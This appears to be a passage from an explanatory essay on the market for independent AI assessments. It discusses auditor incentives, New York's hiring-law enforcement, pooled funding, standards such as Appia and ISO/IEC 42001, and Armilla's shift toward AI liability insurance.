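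New York City did little to check compliance with its AI hiring law. The New York State Comptroller reviewed the city's enforcement up to June 2025 and published the results that December. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the city had examined 32 companies' audits and found one problem, while the Comptroller found at least 17 potential problems in the same set. The Comptroller's staff also made test calls about hiring tools to the city's hotline, and 75% of them never reached the right department.

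Timko and Schmidt, who work for a firm that sells these audits, write in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that some of the 17 potential violations the Comptroller found concerned the auditor's independence. They add that the city denied there was evidence of widespread violations. The city agreed to adopt 10 of the 13 recommendations in full, but declined to investigate all the potential violations.

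New York's experience therefore can't show how much harm the payment arrangement did. Vague rules, missing data and weak enforcement could have produced many of the same results even if the city had chosen and paid every auditor.

### Changing who pays

A randomised trial in the Indian state of Gujarat gives much better evidence, although it concerned pollution. The state required certain industrial plants to hire private auditors to measure their emissions. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Esther Duflo and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment with 473 plants, run with the state regulator. The control plants chose and paid their auditors as usual. For about half the plants, the experiment assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central pool. Technicians repeated a sample of the readings, and in the second year these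 auditors earned more for accuracy.

Under the usual system, auditors reported that 7% of plants broke the limit for particulates, when the true figure was about 59%. Many of their readings were suspiciously just under the limit. Auditors in the new system were about 80% less likely to falsely report that a reading complied. The plants they audited also cut their pollution by about 0.2 standard deviations.

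The trial is strong evidence that hired auditors can be badly wrong and that better incentives can fix much of the problem. But it changed several things together, so it doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the payment and how much from the repeat readings. A lenient AI assessor is also harder to catch, because whether a chatbot's reply is misleading is often a matter of judgement, while a technician can measure smoke from a chimney a second time and get a fairly clear answer.

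*A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) proposes something similar for the largest AI developers. Each company would pay perhaps 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI into a common fund, or roughly $10 million to $50 million a year. The fund, run by an independent nonprofit, would choose and pay the assessors and rotate them after a set period. The paper cites Arthur Andersen, which overlooked signs of fraud at the energy company Enron while auditing its accounts and earning millions from it in consulting fees.

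They also offer an older and more encouraging precedent. After a boiler exploded at a German brewery in 1865, more than 20 businessmen founded an association to inspect and insure steam boilers. Armilla later combined inspection with insurance too, but the boiler owners shared their inspector, so no single owner could easily replace one who was too strict. The association grew into the TÜV inspection bodies.

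A pool could work for smaller vendors too. If 200 of them each paid in $15,000, the $3 million would buy about as many assessments as they could buy separately, and none of them could pick a friendly assessor. It would be hard to get the right vendors to join, because those with weak products would have the most to lose from a strict assessor and could stay out, whereas the plants in Gujarat had to submit an audit by law.

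## What would make buyers ask for assessments and trust them

Few organisations pay for independent assessments, even though people who work on AI assurance mostly agree that the assessments are useful. Partnership on AI, a nonprofit that brings together companies, researchers and civil-society groups, says in its report *Demand and Incentives for External AI Assurance* that vendors currently hire assessors because a law requires it, because they fear lawsuits, or because their customers expect it.

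In *What It Will Take to Fix the AI Assurance Market*, Griffin Wahl of Armilla (2026) summarises the report's reasons why these pressures are weak. Many companies, he writes, don't know what can go wrong with the AI they use or that anyone sells independent assessments. Rules differ between countries and keep changing, so some companies are waiting before they spend money. Developers worry about showing outsiders their models and documents, and some already have testing teams. Wahl's colleague Philip Dawson took part in the workshop that informed the report, so the report isn't entirely separate from Armilla's own case.

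These reasons are plausible, but most assume that buyers who understood assessments would want them. A well-informed buyer could still decide that a month's trial on its own data is better value, particularly since nobody seems to have shown that assessed products fail less often. The report partly allows for this by forecasting that demand will grow as the quality of assessors improves.

In *Can Assurance Help Build AI Systems That We Can Trust?*, Jacob Pratt of the Partnership on AI describes a poll at a Glasgow workshop in which 52% of attendees named low demand as one of the biggest gaps in AI assurance. When the organisers asked what would help, 46% of 76 respondents chose legislation and 41% chose more transparency, such as public registers of AI uses and incident reports. Fewer chose insurance or legal protection. Many attendees probably work in AI assurance, and a law requiring assessments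 would bring them customers. Assessors also told Pratt that clients rarely ask for monitoring after a system is in use.

### Procurement rules and legal protection

Governments buy a lot of software, so their purchasing rules could create demand for assessments without a new law for everyone else. Wahl describes a Partnership on AI proposal under which governments would count an independent assessment in a vendor's favour now and require one from bidders once the market matures. Even a small advantage could justify the cost. If a contract would earn a vendor $300,000 in profit and an assessment raises its chance of winning from 20% to 25%, the assessment is worth $15,000 to the vendor, about what Armilla's assessments cost.

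It seems right for governments to wait before requiring assessments. If they required them today, with no agreed standard for passing, many vendors would look for the cheapest assessor, and some small vendors couldn't afford to bid. Governments could also reward self-attestation. In 2024 the UK government consulted on a self-assessment tool, AI Management Essentials, that it hoped to build into public procurement. A vendor that can satisfy a government buyer by assessing itself has less reason to pay an outsider.

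Legal protection for assessed developers is more controversial. California's Senate Bill 813 proposed exempting developers from tort liability (lawsuits by people they have harmed) if independent panels had reviewed and approved their models. Wahl says the Partnership on AI thinks this would give developers a real incentive to be assessed, but doubts that a blanket exemption shares the risk fairly between developers and the public while the science of evaluation is immature. If a panel mistakenly approved a chatbot that gave someone dangerous medical advice, the injured person could be left without compensation from the developer.

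*The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes two other versions. Under an Ohio bill, courts would presume that a developer isn't liable for the kinds of harm a licensed organisation had checked for. A victim could overcome that presumption only with clear and convincing evidence of, for example, intentional misconduct or lying to the assessor. The bill was still in committee in early August 2026. Connecticut has passed a milder law. From July 2027 the state can license up to five such organisations in a voluntary pilot, and their findings will carry a defined weight in civil cases.

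Gabriel Weil, a law professor, objects that developers who choose and pay their own verifiers will shop around for a lenient one, as bond issuers did with credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. CSIS replies that the verifiers will need a public licence, and that the state bills forbid their staff from owning shares in the companies they check. The CSIS paper received funding from Fathom, the nonprofit that developed the idea of licensed verifiers. Licensing and the ban on owning shares help, but a strict verifier can still lose a client to another licensed one. The incentive to shop around is also stronger when a certificate protects against lawsuits. A vendor that expects to lose $500,000 a year in lawsuits, and could avoid most of that with a certificate, has much more reason to look for a lenient verifier than one that only wants a seal for its website.

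Assessors could also police themselves through professional associations. In a companion report on trust in assessors, the Partnership on AI suggests that these associations vet applicants, publish member lists, investigate complaints and expel members when necessary. This would be easier to set up than state licensing, although an association that depends on membership fees may be slow to expel anyone.

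### What standards add

A buyer comparing two assessed products needs to know whether both faced the same test, which Armilla's tailored assessments couldn't easily show. According to Computer Weekly's *Ada Lovelace use market forces to professionalise AI assurance*, the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, similarly thinks that relying on market incentives instead of regulation will require shared definitions and practices.

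The best-known AI standards aren't product tests. ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for how an organisation manages AI. To certify a company, an outside body checks whether the company has assigned responsibilities, assesses its risks, keeps records and corrects problems. The AI Risk Management Framework from NIST, the US standards agency, is voluntary guidance on identifying, measuring and managing the risks of AI. Companies can adapt it as they like, and NIST doesn't certify companies that follow it.

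Suppose a vendor sells a tool that ranks job applicants. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate can show that the vendor has a procedure for checking bias, and the NIST framework can help it design a good one. But a well-managed vendor can still make a bad tool, and only a test of the tool can show whether it ranks older applicants well below younger ones with similar CVs. A good test result, however, gives buyers little evidence that the vendor would notice if its next version were worse.

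Gemma Galdon-Clavell, who founded the auditing firm Eticas, told Dawson that most standards are either too general, because they cover how organisations are run, or too specific, because they require niche measurements that don't make AI safer. She wants standards to set acceptable ranges for a system's effects on people. Eticas has suggested to clients, for example, that language models used in education should have a rate of unidentified harm or drift below 2%.

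An assessor can test against a number like that. If reviewers check about 150 randomly chosen conversations and find no such failure, they can be 95% confident that the true rate is below 2%. A buyer can also compare two vendors that both meet the limit. Someone still has to decide whether 2% is acceptable. In a school system with 10,000 conversations a day, it would allow up to 200 failures a day.

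### Armilla and the Appia Foundation

Armilla has worked on shared standards for years. Its staff contributed to a certification working group that the Schwartz Reisman Institute convened, according to *Armilla Joins Global Consortium Building Industry Certification Standards for AI Systems* (Dawson, 2026). They also worked with the RAI Institute and supported AI Verify, a testing initiative in Singapore.

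The latest effort, the Appia Foundation, is much larger. The Linux Foundation (2026), a nonprofit that hosts shared technology projects, announced Appia on 17 June 2026, with Armilla among its 13 initial members. Appia plans to turn standards and laws into criteria that an assessor can check. Its specifications have two layers: "Requirements and Guidance" covers what a system has to do, and "Assessment Enablement" covers how to evaluate whether the system does it. For a hiring tool, the first might require the vendor to measure differences between groups, while the second might set the sample size and say what to do about missing data. New York's bias audits show why the second layer matters, since auditors there all had a formula for impact ratios but handled the data very differently.

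Appia also wants companies to reuse each other's evidence. If a developer shows that its language model meets the relevant criteria, a vendor building on that model could rely on the result and test only its own part. Suppose 50 vendors use the same model and would each spend $10,000 testing it. One shared test at that price would save them $490,000, but a mistake in it would affect all 50 products. The Appia Foundation says that each company remains accountable for its own part and use, and that meeting the foundation's specifications doesn't mean a company has complied with the law.

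Appia hasn't settled who will do the checking. It has deliberately left open whether to develop its own certification schemes, which its steering committee will decide. If model developers could vouch for their own models, reusing that evidence would spread self-attestation to every product built on them. Encouragingly, OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* describes third parties checking conformity.

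OpenAI, Google and Microsoft are founding members, so they are helping to write criteria that will cover their own systems. They have useful knowledge of what can be tested, and a standard that the main developers ignored wouldn't help buyers much. But they would also benefit from criteria that their products already meet.

Appia does have some counterweights. Six of its founding members, including Mastercard and Siemens, are there mainly as users of AI, so they have reason to want strict tests of their suppliers (although several sell AI products too). Any member can join the working groups that write the specifications, and anyone can read the results for free. Appia also plans an advisory board for academics, governments and civil society. Still, an outsider can complain about a weak criterion but can't vote against it. It would be a good sign if the finished criteria were strict enough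 to fail some founding members' products.

Dawson argues that no single company should own the criteria, and that privately owned frameworks are less likely to give the market a common basis. That seems correct, and it also applies to the list of more than 100 risk factors that Armilla used in its assessments.

### The insurance argument

Armilla now expects insurers to create much of the demand for assessments. At Appia's launch, Karthik Ramakrishnan said that AI systems become more insurable the more they can be assessed "against credible, shared criteria". Dawson explains that an underwriter considers how a system could fail, then estimates how likely each failure is and how much it would cost. Benchmark scores don't provide those numbers, and past lawsuits mostly involve older, less capable systems, so Dawson wants evidence of how a system behaves in actual use.

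For example, an insurer that knows little about a company's customer-service chatbot might assume a 4% chance each year of a $1 million claim, an expected cost of $40,000. If the insurer concludes from an assessment that the chance is 1%, the expected cost falls to $10,000. The insurer can cut the premium by up to $30,000, so a $15,000 assessment could pay for itself in the first year. If the likely claim were only $200,000, the company could save at most $6,000 a year and might reasonably skip the assessment. This incentive is therefore strongest for companies that face large potential claims.

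It also depends on insurers giving the discount. In 2025 Armilla AI looked forward to a time when better governance "leads to lower premiums and easier coverage". Dawson and Wahl (2026), in *The Next Guardrail for AI Is the Insurance Market*, say that Armilla's underwriting considers outside evaluations and certificates, including evidence of alignment with ISO/IEC 42001, but they don't say how much this lowers the premium. A management-system certificate is also fairly weak evidence about a product, and Dawson wrote five months later that governance policies alone don't establish how a model performs.

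Dawson's historical model is Underwriters Laboratories, which began testing electrical products in 1894 with support from the fire insurance industry. Its mark told people that a product met recognised safety expectations. Fire insurers lost money when buildings burned down, so they had good reason to want strict tests. Appia, by contrast, has only one founding member from the insurance industry, Armilla.

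Dawson admits that AI differs from electrical equipment such as toasters, which stay much the same after passing a laboratory test. AI can change after release, and a chatbot might run on a new model a month after it was tested. AI can also behave differently from one use to another, and one model can underlie many products. Dawson thinks the basic logic still holds, with standards setting expectations and independent assessments producing evidence that insurers can use.

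It probably holds if assessors keep renewing the evidence. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a competitor of Armilla's, does something like this. CSIS reports that the company makes cover conditional on certification against its own standard for AI agents, with outside evaluations every quarter. Here insurance creates demand for assessment, although the insurer also wrote the standard.

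Insurers face a harder problem when many customers rely on the same model. Suppose an insurer sells 1,000 policies, each with a 1% chance a year of a $1 million claim. If the failures are independent, it can expect to pay about $10 million a year and will rarely pay more than $20 million. If all 1,000 customers depend on one model and fail together, the average cost is the same, but the insurer has a 1% chance each year of losing $1 billion. Testing each customer's product separately doesn't remove that risk, which is one reason insurers offer so little cover.

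Cyber insurance is also a discouraging precedent. Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff, whose 2025 study CSIS discusses, found that cyber insurers competed on price and breadth of cover more than on making their customers secure. CSIS blames a lack of good verification, shared standards and data on incidents. Those gaps probably mattered, but competition could cause the same problem even if they were filled. An insurer that insists on a $15,000 assessment may lose customers to one that only asks them to fill in a form.

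The Partnership on AI expects insurance to increase demand for independent assessment eventually, but says assurance has to develop further first. Insurers need good assessments to set accurate prices, and assessors would like insurers to bring them customers, so each industry is partly waiting for the other.

### Armilla's move into insurance

Armilla began selling AI liability insurance in April 2025. Its performance warranty had repaid at most the licence fee, whereas liability insurance can help pay when someone sues an insured company over harm its AI caused. Armilla's current policy covers model errors and invented answers, privacy breaches, biased or harmful output, regulatory violations and intellectual property infringement, up to $25 million per company.

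That much coverage is plenty for many ordinary mistakes, such as the false information from Air Canada's chatbot that cost the airline 812 Canadian dollars. But the same coverage would pay less than 2% of the $1.5 billion that Anthropic agreed to pay to settle a copyright case. CSIS, which gives both figures, says that none of these specialist insurers offers more than about $50 million.

Armilla doesn't appear to have published how many claims its customers have made or how much insurers have paid, so outsiders can't tell whether the systems it rated as safer lead to fewer losses. Armilla is a managing general agent, meaning it chooses and prices risks on behalf of other insurers, such as Chaucer and Axis Capital. As with the warranty, these insurers bear most or all of the losses, so the pressure on Armilla to be strict is probably mostly indirect.

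Demand for this insurance could grow quickly. Most business policies don't mention AI, so customers have often assumed that they cover it. According to CSIS, more than 60 US insurers filed for AI exclusions in 2026, and state regulators had approved over 80% of such requests by April. A company that loses this cover may have to buy a separate policy, and the underwriter can then ask for evidence about its systems. The Geneva Association, an insurance think tank, surveyed 600 corporate insurance decision-makers. Over 90% said they needed cover for AI risks, and more than two-thirds said they would pay at least 10% more for it, though fewer may do so in practice.

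New competitors are arriving. Insurance Business' *AI exclusions are spreading* (2026) reports that Harbor, a San Francisco start-up, raised $10 million to monitor companies' AI agents, block harmful actions and insure the remaining risk. Harbor therefore combines the two activities that Adamson saw as inherently in conflict when AutoAlign left Armilla. The conflict may be milder here, because Harbor plans to put its own money behind the risk and would lose some of it if its protections failed.

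In Ivey's case study, published in October 2025, business students consider whether Ramakrishnan should pursue Armilla's proven assurance product, the emerging insurance market, or both. Armilla had three products at different stages of maturity. It has since put insurance first. By March 2026 it described itself as an "AI insurance and underwriting firm", though it still offered independent verification of models. Dawson, who in 2023 had urged buyers to commission audits, is now Armilla's head of distribution.

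Armilla's move from assessments to insurance is some evidence, though not conclusive, that few companies will pay for assessment alone. If many enterprise buyers had wanted assessments, Armilla would have had less reason to move away from a product that already worked. Wahl also says that demand for outside assurance is well below where it needs to be. But Armilla could have preferred insurance even with a healthy assessment business, because a vendor may buy one assessment for $15,000 and not return for years, while an insurance customer pays every year and pays more for a higher limit. Dawson says Armilla made the move because its evaluation work had pointed to a larger gap in insurance.

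The change also means that buyers may learn less. A vendor that paid Armilla for an assessment received a public report, however brief, to show its customers, but an underwriter can keep its findings private. A hospital that hears its supplier has $25 million of AI cover knows that an insurer accepted the risk, but it may not know the price, the exclusions or how often the product makes mistakes.
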